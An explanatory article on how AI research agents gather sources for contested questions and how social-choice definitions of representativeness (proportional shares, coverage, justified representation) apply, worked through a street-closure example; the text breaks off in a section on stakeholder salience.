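# Making AI research agents retrieve representative viewpoints on contested topics

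## How a research agent gathers sources and where viewpoints drop out

A research agent is an AI system that plans web searches, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations, often over many rounds and without further help from the user. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen team all offer one under the name "deep research", and a general-purpose language model with a search tool does much the same job. For a question with a known answer, the agent's choice of sources mostly affects whether the report is right, but on a contested question it also determines whose views the reader sees. Finding a representative range of views is partly a problem in information retrieval (the study of search systems) and partly one in social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

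Enough people now ask AI civic questions for this to matter. In late September 2026, 21% of US adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). On the narrower question of who was using chatbots for election information, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports 8% in mid-October, though about half of US adults use chatbots for something. Worldwide, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). In the 27 markets where its survey asked about clicking through to sources, 9% of people used AI for news and only 4% said they always or often went on to the original source. These surveys cover all kinds of chatbots, so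 they measure the possible audience for research agents, not the number of people who already ask for full reports.

### From question to cited report

Suppose a resident asks an agent whether the city should close a shopping street to cars. The agent may first ask a clarifying question, such as whether the street would close all day or only at weekends. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) treat this exchange as the first stage of the work, but agents often skip it. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet 36 times. Most runs included a request to attend to "growth" or "resilience", but neither agent ever asked what those words meant.

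The agent then makes a plan. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, divides the work into planning, writing queries, exploring the web and writing the report. The plan splits the question into smaller ones, which for the street might be about air quality, shop takings and the experience of other cities. The agent writes one or more search queries for each of these, and can use the results of earlier searches to word later ones.

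The queries go to a retriever, the component that takes a query and returns documents in order of estimated relevance. For a web agent this is usually a commercial search engine. Retrievers combine several signals, such as matching keywords, and many of them also use embedding similarity. A neural network turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands of them), having learned to place texts with similar meanings close together. The retriever then compares the query's vector $q$ with a document's vector $d$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

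$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little to do with each other. For example, using made-up vectors of two numbers each, if the query is at (0.8, 0.6), an article about exhaust fumes at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96, and a letter about parking for disabled people at (0, 1) scores 0.6. The score reflects subject and wording. It doesn't account for whose view a document presents or how many higher-ranked documents already make the same point.

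In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers from documents retrieved for it. In the basic version, the system searches once and the model works with whatever comes back. A research agent can look at the results and search again if it judges that something is missing.

The agent first sees a list of search results. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, built a test environment that follows the format of widely used agent search tools, in which each result has a title, a web address and the first 40 words or so of the article. The agent uses this information to decide what to open. The candidate pool consists of all the documents returned across every round of searching, and the agent reads some of them.

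The number of documents an agent reads varies widely. In the comparisons in *SEEDS* (2026), an agent called Search-o1 ran about three searches per question and read ten documents in full for each search, averaging between 18 and 47 documents depending on the set of questions. An agent that chose documents from previews read about three. Citation counts vary widely too. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports 113 links per question from Google's deep research agent and 41 from OpenAI's, compared with 3 to 24 from ordinary models with search. Even a long list of links may reflect a narrow range of sources, because Fan and colleagues found that deep research systems frequently rely on a few sources and repeat their content from section to section.

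Last, a model writes the report. In larger systems, this may not be the model that read the sources. The annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describe a system in which a planner draws up the plan, several researchers each hand over a one-page note, and a writer works from the plan, the notes and a numbered list of web addresses.

### Settled questions, contested questions and viewpoints

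Much of the research on search agents uses questions with one checkable answer. Fan and colleagues contrast these with open-ended requests, which call for investigation and synthesis. An open-ended request can still be uncontested, such as one for a history of a city's tram network, which hardly anyone would argue over. A question is contested when informed people answer it differently and would still do so if they agreed on the facts, because they want different things or weigh the same things differently.

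Most contested questions have parts that are settled or at least answerable. Researchers can measure whether shops lose business when a street closes to cars, but they can't measure whether cleaner air would be worth a loss of, say, 3%. An agent that treats both questions alike will either present a value judgement as a finding or present a finding as one opinion among several.

A text's stance is whether it supports, opposes or is neutral towards a stated proposal. A viewpoint is a position together with the main reason for it. If a parent wants the street closed because of exhaust fumes and a café owner wants it closed to make room for tables, they have the same stance but different viewpoints.

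### The street

Suppose people in the city hold four viewpoints about the street. The agent's searches have returned 20 documents, of which it will read five, and someone has polled the people the decision would affect. The last column of the table shows what the agent gets if it takes the five documents the retriever ranks highest.

| Viewpoint | Documents in the pool | Share of the pool | Share in the poll | Documents in the top five |
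|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close it, for air and safety | 12 | 60% | 52% | 4 |
| B: keep it open, because trade would suffer | 5 | 25% | 28% | 1 |
| C: close it, but allow delivery hours | 2 | 10% | 12% | 0 |
| D: close it, but allow access for disabled people | 1 | 5% | 8% | 0 |

One affected person in five holds a viewpoint that appears in none of the documents the agent reads, but an evaluator who checked only for and against would still pass the selection. A, C and D all favour closing the street, so 72% of those polled support the proposal in some form and 28% oppose it. The top five documents include four supporters and one opponent, which is the closest split possible with five places (72% of five is 3.6).

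Viewpoints drop out partly because the agent selects only five of the 20 documents. If it chose five at random, it would miss D three times in four, and both C and D about two times in five. A viewpoint with a single document needs either luck or a rule that ensures its inclusion. The agent could still represent more people with five documents. The one D document also supports delivery hours, so the people who hold C approve of it too. Replacing one of the four A documents with it would give another 20% of those polled a source they can accept.

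### Five points of loss

A viewpoint can fail to reach the reader because nobody published it, no query finds it, the search ranks it too low, the agent does not open the page, or the report omits it. Moderate losses at these five points compound. If a viewpoint had an independent four-in-five chance of getting past each one, it would reach the reader about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The chances are probably not independent, since a view with few well-known publishers is likely to do badly at several points in a row. The remedy depends on where the viewpoint is lost, because a better rule for choosing among the 20 documents cannot help a viewpoint that none of them contains.

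Viewpoints first drop out at publication, which the agent can't control. A campaign group for cleaner air has a website and someone to write for it, while a courier who needs to unload at seven in the morning probably has neither. In the street example, the pool already underrepresents D, which accounts for 8% of the people but 5% of the documents. If nobody has written up a view, the agent can at most find indirect traces of it, such as a poll or the minutes of a public consultation, or state in the report that the view is missing.

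An agent can miss a published view if its queries are too narrow. If the plan covers air quality, shop takings and other cities, the agent will find a page about parking bays for disabled drivers only by chance. Zhang and colleagues list this as a weakness of current methods, which tend to produce overly narrow queries on open-ended problems. Training may be part of the reason. In many of the systems they survey, developers train the model to search by trial and error and reward it when the final answer is correct and properly formatted. A contested question has no single correct answer to check against, so the model gets no reward for finding a second viewpoint.

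The ranking then determines which documents are easy to see. A retriever normally scores each document against the query separately, so twelve documents that make the case for A can all score well, and the seventh isn't ranked lower for repeating the first six. Order also affects what the agent does next. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) fixed the pool of documents for each of 36 debate questions and ran a publicly available research agent in pairs, with supporting documents ranked first in one run and opposing documents first in the other. Both runs began with the same query. By the fourth round, they were issuing different queries in 63.9% of pairs and had picked different sequences of documents in 75%. On a scale from −1 (opposed) to +1 (in favour), the average stance of the first two documents read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. Real search engines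 seldom sort results by stance, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect on an ordinary search, but it does show that a lopsided first page leads to lopsided searches later.

More documents drop out between the search results and the reading, partly because some agents open few pages or none. Sharma and Suchdev studied two agents. The one built on an Anthropic model cited an average of 35 sources per report but opened no pages in any of its 18 runs, writing from the search results alone. The one built on an OpenAI model opened documents and searched inside them, but it cited seven per report, and 94% of its citations went to the same nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) reports that GPT Luna 5.6 with web search opened only 19% of the pages it cited. If the D document begins with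 two paragraphs on the history of the street, an agent that reads only a 40-word excerpt can't tell that it is about access. Even when an agent opens a page, software often extracts passages before the model sees anything. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) traced passages known to support an answer through such a pipeline and found that some never reached the agent.

The last point at which a viewpoint can drop out is the writing of the report. Hagar gave six models the same ten search results for each of five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. With no information about the user, the Claude models cited between 6.4 and 7.3 of the ten on average and the GPT models between 2.6 and 3.1, which leaves much less room for a minority view in the GPT models' answers. Where researchers pass one-page notes to a separate writer, the notes can also leave a viewpoint out. Even when the report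 cites a source, it may not include the source's point. Singha Roy and colleagues describe "smoothing", in which a model merges mixed sources into a conclusion more decisive than those sources support, for example by dropping the conditions under which a claim holds. C and D are both A with a condition attached, so a sentence saying that most residents want the street closed could cite all three and mention neither the delivery hours nor the disabled access.

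## What it means for a set of sources to be representative

An agent with 20 documents about the street and time to read five needs a way to judge which five to choose. Telling it to pick a representative five is not enough, because people use "representative" in several senses. For the street, those senses lead to different selections, and some leave out people whom others include.

### What people mean by the word

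Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, found that "representative" can mean typical, proportionate (the sample has the same make-up as the population), covering the full range, or, more loosely, inclusive. In the street example, a typical set would be five A documents, because A, closing the street for air and safety, is the most common view. A proportionate set would be mostly A with some B. A covering set would have a document for each viewpoint, and an inclusive set might give more space to disabled residents on the grounds that public debate tends to overlook them.

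When Anders Kiaer proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, statisticians doubted that a part could stand for the whole, and some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. By the 1920s, they mostly argued about how to choose the sample. They could pick people at random, which kept the surveyor's preferences out of the choice, or deliberately, so that the sample matched the population on known features such as occupation. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper helped establish random selection, and it applied the word "representative" to the method instead of the sample. Neyman considered a method representative if it gives sound estimates with known precision, even though any one sample may be lopsided.

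That works for a statistician who can publish a margin of error, but less well for someone reading a single report. Five documents drawn at random from the pool would be a fair sample by Neyman's standard, but would usually miss D. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Frederick Stephan, who observed in 1939 that good long-run averages offer "but little aid and comfort to the victim of a poor draw". A reader who asks about the street once gets only one draw, so the test has to apply to the five documents themselves.

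The political sense of "representative" is older. Hanna Pitkin, a political theorist, described one kind of representation as standing for others by being like them, but people also choose representatives for their knowledge or judgement. Chasalow and Levy give the example of American crop reports. In 1862 a farming magazine asked readers in each town to choose a man of good judgement to estimate the local harvest, and the Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters were useful because they weren't like other farmers. When the estimates proved inaccurate in the 1920s, officials asked farmers to report only on their own farms, and accuracy then depended heavily on whether the farmers who replied resembled the rest.

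Documents can stand for people in both ways. A courier's post about unloading at seven in the morning is an example of what couriers think, while a disability charity may speak for D in a briefing even if the briefing's author isn't disabled. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) proposes one measure for the opinions in news recommendations and another for whether people from minority groups appear in them. The definitions below concern opinions, so a set of sources could meet any of them without including a document by a disabled author.

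Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "representative" "can rarely stand alone", because a claim that a sample is representative is incomplete without a population and the respects in which the sample matches it. For the street closure, the population could be everyone in the city, everyone the closure would affect, or everyone who has written about it. The poll in the example asked affected people. A citywide poll would probably find a smaller share of people who care about delivery hours, so the "proportionate" set of sources would change too.

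### Matching shares

Let $k$ be the number of places and $p_v$ the share of people who hold viewpoint $v$. A selection is proportional to the population if the number of documents for each viewpoint, $s_v$, satisfies

$$s_v \approx k\,p_v$$

For the street, with five places, this gives 2.6 documents for A, 1.4 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.4 for D. The agent can only read whole documents, so it needs a rounding rule. The largest-remainder rule gives each viewpoint the whole-number part of its share (two for A, one for B), then gives the remaining places to the viewpoints with the largest fractions. The two remaining places go to A and C, so the result is 3 A, 1 B, 1 C and 0 D.

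Rounding affects the result more than one might expect. *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (Aziz, 2018) describes a rule that fills one place at a time. It divides each group's size by one more than the number of places the group already holds, and gives the next place to the group with the highest ratio. This is known in parliaments as the D'Hondt method. On the same poll it gives 3 A, 2 B and nothing for C or D, because B's ratio for a second place (28/2 = 14) is slightly higher than C's for a first (12). Both results are proportional in the ordinary sense.

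The case for population shares is that they count everyone equally. They also keep readers from misjudging how common a view is, since someone who sees four sources for a view and one against will probably assume that most people hold it. The objection is that small groups disappear when there are few places. With ten places instead of five, largest remainders would give 5 A, 3 B, 1 C and 1 D, so whether D is included depends on how many sources the agent reads.

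Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, apply the same idea to a model's answers under the name *distributional pluralism*. A model has this property, relative to a chosen population, if it is as likely to give each answer as a member of that population would be:

$$P_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{population}}(y\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ an answer. This suits a model that stands in for survey respondents and answers the same question thousands of times. A research agent writes one report, so it would have to reproduce the distribution inside the report.

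Sorensen and colleagues point out that somebody has to pick the population, that common opinions come up often even when they are harmful, and that many open-ended questions have no frequency data. The lack of data is probably the biggest obstacle for a research agent, since hardly anyone polls the users of a particular street. A close match can also leave out an answer entirely. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine a group whose members choose three answers in shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and a system that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The prediction misplaces only a tenth of the total, but it omits an answer that one person in ten gave. D is in much the same position under largest remainders.

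Without a poll, the agent can use the target $s_v \approx k\,d_v$, where $d_v$ is viewpoint $v$'s share of the pool of documents found. The street's pool gives 3.0, 1.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which rounds to 3 A, 1 B, 1 C and 0 D, and this matches the poll's result only by luck. If a traders' association posted 30 more pages against the closure, B would have 35 of the 50 documents, and the agent would read four B documents and one A, although 28% of the people affected hold B.

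*Proportional Rankings* (Skowron, Lackner and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work on online voting platforms that describes the problem of "noisy minorities", in which a small and very active group floods the system with contributions and looks far more popular than it is. A web agent's own queries also shape the pool, so a run of searches about air quality would make A seem to deserve most of the places.

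Vrijenhoek and colleagues compare the opinions in a reader's recommendations with those in the pool of available articles, yet they describe a perfect match as representative of the opinions "in society". This assumes that the pool itself represents society, which might be defensible for a newspaper whose editors have worked to balance their output but is much harder to defend for a set of search results.

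Pool shares are still the right target if the user wants to know what the local press has said about the closure. They can also expose gross omissions without a poll. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) examines a summary of statements selected from a larger collection on local issues. It reports that 21% of the statements in the collection were about infrastructure and transit, but the summary included none of them. Urban planning and the environment made up 16% of the collection and half of the summary. These are topics rather than viewpoints, but a gap of that size would be a good reason to check the summary again.

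### Every viewpoint at least once

A covering set contains at least one document for every viewpoint on the list ($s_v \ge 1$). In the street example, one document for each of the four viewpoints fills four of the five places, and if the fifth goes to the largest group, the result is 2 A, 1 B, 1 C and 1 D. The argument for covering is that the reader learns more, since a third document on exhaust fumes adds little to the first two, while the only document on disabled access may contain a consideration the reader had never thought of.

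Sorensen and colleagues call the corresponding property of a model *Overton pluralism*, after the Overton window, a political scientists' term for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. They define a reasonable answer as one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or that "significant swaths of the population" would agree with. The window for a question $x$ is the set of all its reasonable answers,

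$$W(x)=\{y : y \text{ is a reasonable answer to } x\}$$

and a response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains all of them. One text can do this by bringing the answers together, which is close to what a good report on a contested question does anyway.

An agent could score well on coverage just by listing every position it can think of, so Wu and Bodhwani pair it with a measure of validity. If $O_H$ is the set of viewpoints that people support and $O_M$ is the set that the system presents,

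$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_H|},\qquad \text{validity}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

The retriever's top five documents have a coverage of 0.5 (A and B out of four) and a validity of 1. A report that gave all four viewpoints plus one that nobody holds would have a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.8.

A list doesn't show how much support each viewpoint has, so a reader who sees four in a row may take them to be equally common or equally well supported. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this danger of false balance. They suggest that the model could state how much support each answer has, but note that the models of 2024 were bad at this.

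Coverage also depends on how finely the list divides viewpoints. Wu and Bodhwani use car-free streets as an illustration, with three positions: expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep the current access. On that list C and D are one viewpoint, so a single document about delivery hours would cover it and nobody would notice that disabled access was missing. The effect is larger for any rule that gives viewpoints equal weight. People who want exemptions get a third of the places if C and D count as one of three viewpoints, but half if they count as two of four, even though no one's opinion has changed.

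Then someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Using a polling threshold still requires judgment, because D is in the window if the threshold is 5% support but not if it is 10%. Experts could judge the answers instead, though Sorensen and colleagues doubt that this would scale to many questions. They also allow for restrictions from above, such as safety rules, which in practice means that the company behind the model decides. The two parts of their definition, evidence and support, can also conflict. A view might have decent evidence and almost no supporters, or millions of supporters and no evidence. For factual claims, it seems clear that evidence should take priority, and a later section covers weighting by evidence.

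Benchmarks mostly take their lists from views that people have expressed. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a benchmark that has 60 questions and groups participants by the opinions they wrote. A judge model predicts how well a response would represent each participant, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the benchmark averages the scores within each group. Another benchmark, PluralEval, extracts its opinions from crowd discussions, according to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026). Neither method captures a view whose holders weren't in the survey or the discussion, which could realistically be the case for the couriers.

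*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that a model's Overton score has a moderate negative correlation with its political neutrality. The correlation doesn't show that neutrality reduces coverage, but it suggests that a bland, central answer is a poor substitute for a complete one.

### Equal room for each side

If $k$ places are split equally among $m$ sides, each side gets $k/m$. Broadcasters do something like this when they invite one speaker for a motion and one against. The reasoning is that a debate should test arguments, and an argument doesn't get better because more people believe it.

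Vrijenhoek and colleagues connect this choice to theories of democracy. In the participatory model, the media should reflect opinion in society, so common views get more room. In the deliberative model, citizens should confront views they hadn't considered, so every opinion gets the same room. In the critical model, the media should amplify people whom the powerful ignore, so the shares are reversed. They use one formula for all three models and change only the distribution they compare the recommendations with. They say that no model is inherently better and leave the choice to each media company.

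Weighting viewpoints by the inverse of their poll shares can exclude the majority view when there are few places. If the agent gave each of the street's viewpoints a weight of one divided by its poll share and then allocated the five places by largest remainders, it would choose one source for B, two for C, two for D and none for A. Few readers would accept a report on the closure that left out the majority's reasons for supporting it.

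Equal room is less extreme, but it depends on choosing the right sides. If the sides are for and against closing the street, five places might split three to two. The definition doesn't determine which supporters get the three places, so all three could go to A, leaving C and D with none, as in the retriever's top five. Dividing those three places among A, C and D by size would make the full set 2 A, 2 B and 1 C, with D still missing. Splitting places equally among all four viewpoints avoids this, and with five places the result is nearly the same as coverage.

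Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't expect each set of news recommendations to contain the full spectrum of views, as long as all the recommendations together do. A reader who opens a news app every day may well see the other side tomorrow, but someone who asks an agent for a report on the street probably won't ask again.

### Weight by what people stand to lose

The definitions so far treat a resident who would enjoy quieter shopping the same as one who could no longer reach the pharmacy. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power over a decision should be proportional to a person's stake in it. They think equal votes are fine in general elections, where stakes are roughly comparable. For other decisions, their principle implies that everyone with a stake, and no one else, should have some power.

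Their subject is formal decision-making, so applying it to sources is an analogy, though a natural one. If person $i$ has a stake $w_i$, the target is

$$s_v \approx k\,\frac{\sum_{i\in v} w_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

where the upper sum runs over the people who hold viewpoint $v$. Suppose everyone's stake is 1 except for the people who hold D, whose stake is 2. Largest remainders then give 2 A, 1 B, 1 C and 1 D, the same as coverage. If D's stake were 10, the result would be 2 A, 1 B, 0 C and 2 D, which would push out the couriers and call for a second D document that the pool doesn't have.

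Weighting viewpoints by stakes is difficult because no poll measures stakes, everyone has a reason to exaggerate their own, and an agent that guessed them would be making a political judgement on the reader's behalf. Philosophers also disagree about how to weight people by stakes. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, describe three versions for votes. One weights each person's vote by how much the particular decision affects them. Another gives everyone the same total voting power to spread over all the decisions that affect them. A third, which they attribute to Brighouse and Fleurbaey, also adjusts for how well off people are. An agent could still make sure that the people with most to lose appear at least once, without estimating how much more they would lose than others.

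### Justified representation

Social choice theory has a definition that needs no list of viewpoints. It comes from approval voting for committees, in which each voter approves as many candidates as they like and a rule picks $k$ winners. Here the candidates are documents, and a person "approves" a document if it makes a case that they accept. Suppose there are $n$ people, person $i$ approves the set of documents $R_i$, and the agent selects a set $W$ of $k$ documents. Aziz defines *justified representation* as the condition that, for every group of people $X$,

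$$|X|\ge \frac{n}{k}\ \text{ and }\ \bigcap_{i\in X}R_i\neq\emptyset \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W\cap\bigcup_{i\in X}R_i\neq\emptyset$$

The left side describes a group that is large enough and has at least one document that all its members approve. The right side requires at least one member to approve a document in the selection. The threshold is $n/k$ because, if $n$ people share $k$ places equally, each place belongs to $n/k$ of them.

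Suppose the street has 100 people, divided among the viewpoints in the same shares as in the poll, so that a group of 20 deserves one of the five places. Assume that each person approves only the documents for their own viewpoint, except that the 12 people who hold C also approve the D document, because it supports delivery hours too. The 20 people who hold C or D then all approve the D document. None of them approves anything in the retriever's top five (4 A and 1 B) or in the D'Hondt selection (3 A and 2 B), so both selections break the rule.

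The proportional selection of 3 A, 1 B and 1 C passes, because the 12 people who hold C approve the C document and the rule requires only one satisfied member. The other eight people in the group have no source they approve. If the agent swapped the C document for the D document, all 100 people would have a source they approve, and A and B would keep all their places.

Another weakness of justified representation is that it doesn't constrain the remaining places once everyone approves at least one document. One A document, three B documents and the D document would also pass, even though B would have three of the five places with the support of 28 people. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, make the same point with seven places, where two very popular opinions might satisfy the rule and leave the other five places unconstrained.

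Stronger versions close this gap. *Proportional justified representation*, which Aziz also defines, covers groups that deserve more than one place. If at least $\ell n/k$ people all approve at least $\ell$ of the same documents, the selection must include at least $\ell$ documents that are each approved by at least one member of the group. The 52 people who hold A are enough for two places, so the selection for the street must include at least two A documents, one B, and one from C or D, with one place left over. Proportional allocation gives that place to a third A and coverage gives it to D, and both selections meet the requirement. *Extended justified representation* is stricter and requires at least one member of the group to approve at least $\ell$ of the selected documents.

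*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduces *balanced justified representation* for summarising many people's free-text opinions in a few statements. Each person should have one statement that expresses their view well, so the method matches every person to a statement, with about $n/k$ people per statement. The selection fails if a group of at least $n/k$ people would all rate some statement at or above a certain level, but each rates their own match below that level. This rules out the set with three B documents, because its single A document can take only 20 of the 52 people who hold A, and the other 32 are matched to something they don't accept.

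Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They collected opinions from 100 US residents, used a language model to write five statements, and then matched the statements to a new sample of 100 people. In the new sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well". This is encouraging for a subject on which people disagree deeply, but the system could write new statements to fit people's views, whereas a research agent has to choose from existing documents.

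A research agent also may not know in advance how many documents it will read. Skowron and colleagues define proportionality for a whole ranking, so that the first $k$ documents are fair wherever the reader stops. A group with a share $\alpha$ of the people, who all approve the same $\lambda$ documents, has a justifiable demand on the first $k$ positions of

$$\min(\lfloor \alpha k\rfloor,\ \lambda)$$

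documents, where $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ means rounding down. Ranking the street's documents by how many people approve them would put all twelve A documents first, and 48 people out of 100 would find nothing for themselves in the top twelve. Under the formula, B can demand a document by position 4, and C and D together can demand one by position 5. D alone has no claim until position 13. It isn't always possible to meet every group's demand at once, and Skowron and colleagues prove that deciding whether some ranking does so is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases.

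A related problem arises when the agent merges several rankings, such as one by relevance and one by importance to the people affected. Lederer (2025) notes in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* that most classic methods, given two opposite rankings, return the one with more weight, even if the weights are 51% and 49%. Lederer instead requires the merged ranking to agree with each input on a share of document pairs at least equal to that input's weight, rounded down. If the agent gave importance a weight of 30%, importance would then be sure to affect the order.

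### What the guarantee costs

Making room for one group means leaving out a document that scored higher on something else, such as relevance. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, measure this for comments on online platforms. If $f$ adds up the scores of the selected items, the *price* of justified representation is

$$P=\frac{\text{highest } f \text{ of any set of } k}{\text{highest } f \text{ of any set of } k \text{ that satisfies the rule}}$$

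A price of 1 means that meeting the guarantee doesn't lower the score. The price can be arbitrarily high, because a score based only on the text might be high for exactly the comments that a large group rejects.

The price is much lower when people fall into a few groups and the members of each group all approve some item in common. With $\gamma$ groups, $\gamma$ items are enough to satisfy the rule, and the other $k-\gamma$ places can go to the highest scorers, so the price is at most $k/(k-\gamma)$. The street has three such groups (A, B, and C with D), so the bound is 2.5 for five documents and 1.18 for twenty. The actual price can be well below the bound. If a document's score is the number of people who approve it, the five highest-scoring documents are all A documents, with 260 approvals in total. The best set that satisfies the rule has three A documents, one B document and the D document,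 with 204 approvals, so the price is 260/204, or about 1.27.

Revel and colleagues tested the rule on ten questions about campus protests and the right to assemble, from two sessions with about 300 participants each. When they selected the eight comments with the most approvals for each question, 18% of participants approved none of the eight, and adding the rule reduced this to 5%. When they scored comments by the lowest approval rate among left, centre and right, the rule reduced the figure from 15% to 4%. When they used a text classifier that looks for qualities such as reasoning and respect, it fell from 4% to 2%. The best total score without the rule was on average 1.05, 1.06 and 1.18 times the best score with it, respectively. These ratios were low partly because no question needed more than two comments to satisfy the rule.

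Hafid and colleagues compared more methods on data from the same platform, including justified representation, its balanced version, and a new variant that also avoids near-duplicates. On controversial questions, the most approved opinions represented people no better than randomly chosen ones, and sometimes worse. The rules based on justified representation did best when only two or three opinions were selected. No method was best on every criterion. The one designed for diversity covered the range of opinion best, while the one designed for consensus found the most widely acceptable statements. The main results rest on only two controversial questions, both about protests, though the researchers found the same pattern in data from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK.

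In both experiments, participants voted on some of the comments and the platform estimated the rest of the votes. A research agent has no votes to start from. Given 20 web pages, it would have to guess who would approve of which, perhaps by using a language model to stand in for the voters, and the guarantee would be only as good as those guesses. Revel and colleagues also ask whether platforms should count all users or only those who saw a post. In the street example, the equivalent question is whom to poll.

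### Choosing a definition for the question

The table shows how the five places would be divided under each definition. The last column uses the same assumptions about approval as above. Under equal room, supporters of the closure get three places, divided among A, C and D by size.

| Definition | A | B | C | D | People in 100 who approve none of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the retriever's top five) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
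| Proportional to the poll | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Proportional to the pool | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Every viewpoint at least once | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal room for each side | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Weight by stakes, with D counted twice | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Justified representation, then most approvals | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The right definition depends on what the user asks about the street. If the user asks what residents think, the agent should report each view's share of the population. If the user asks how local papers have reported on the closure, the agent should give each view's share in those papers and say which papers it searched. A user who wants the arguments needs coverage, and equal room suits a briefing for a debate with two teams. If the user asks whether the city should close the street, coverage seems the best starting point, but the agent should check that it includes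 the people who would lose most. Whether shops lose trade is a factual question, so the agent should follow the evidence rather than divide places among opinions.

A poll also removes some of the conflict between proportionality and coverage. Five documents can show shares only in steps of 20%, so they can't accurately show that 8% of people hold D. The agent can instead give the exact figure in one sentence citing the poll, and use the five documents to explain the reasons people hold their views. Without a poll, the agent should avoid suggesting that the number of sources reflects the number of people.

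The reader needs to know which definition the agent used, as well as the population and the list of viewpoints. For the street, two sentences would be enough: "These five sources cover the four viewpoints found in the search, but the number of sources for each viewpoint does not reflect its support. In a poll of people the closure would affect, 52% wanted a full closure, 28% no closure, 12% delivery hours and 8% disabled access."

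## Listing the viewpoints and recognising them in documents

The street example started from a list of four viewpoints, but a real agent starts with only a question. It has to list the viewpoints itself, and it can't keep a place for disabled access if it hasn't identified that viewpoint. It then has to work out which documents contain each viewpoint. Mistakes in either step do the most damage to less common viewpoints.

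### Lists that people have already made

A survey is a natural source for the list because it can also supply the reference shares. But surveys with fixed answers usually record what people think, not why. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) introduces BERDS, a benchmark that tests whether a search returns documents for every perspective on a question. Of its 3,208 questions, 1,176 come from a US survey panel. For each of these, GPT-4 wrote one supporting and one opposing statement, regardless of how many answers the survey offered. A list made this way would have only two entries for the street example, one for and one against.

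Open-ended survey questions bring in more viewpoints. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) had laypeople read short scenarios about generative AI harming the news media, then asked who could prevent the harm and what they should do. Each type of harm drew 48 suggestions on average, which the researchers cut to 23 by merging similar ones and dropping those that could not become policy. An agent using this method would need to ask who would be affected, because people who can act on a problem are often not the ones who suffer from it. It would also need to merge answers carefully. Barnett and colleagues lost little by merging "Congress" and "Federal Government" into "Government", but merging delivery hours and disabled access into "exemptions" could hide the difference between two separate concerns.

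On debate sites such as Kialo, users arrange the arguments for and against a claim in a tree, so the reasons are already separated. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) uses 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, an average of 7.6 per topic. Chen and Choi got only 2.9 per question from the same site, mainly because they kept one "yes" and one "no" for most questions. But Kialo's users argue about general questions, so they may well have covered car-free city centres but are unlikely to mention that a particular street has the only pharmacy with a ramp.

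Consultation records are much better on local detail. In *Stakeholder Suite*, Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues (2025) describe software that the French energy company ENGIE uses to follow disputes over its projects. In their experience, transcripts of public debates and stakeholders' own blogs and posts contain the most arguments, while press articles and official documents mostly supply context. If the council has consulted residents about the street, the agent should probably look for those records first. The records still leave out people who never heard about the consultation or couldn't attend.

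### Why power is the wrong way to rank the list

A stakeholder is a person or group that can affect a decision or is affected by it. In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) set out an influential management theory of which stakeholders get attention, based on three attributes. A group has power if it can get its way, legitimacy if others accept its claim as proper, and urgency if its claim is pressing. The more of these attributes a group has, the more attention managers are likely to give it.

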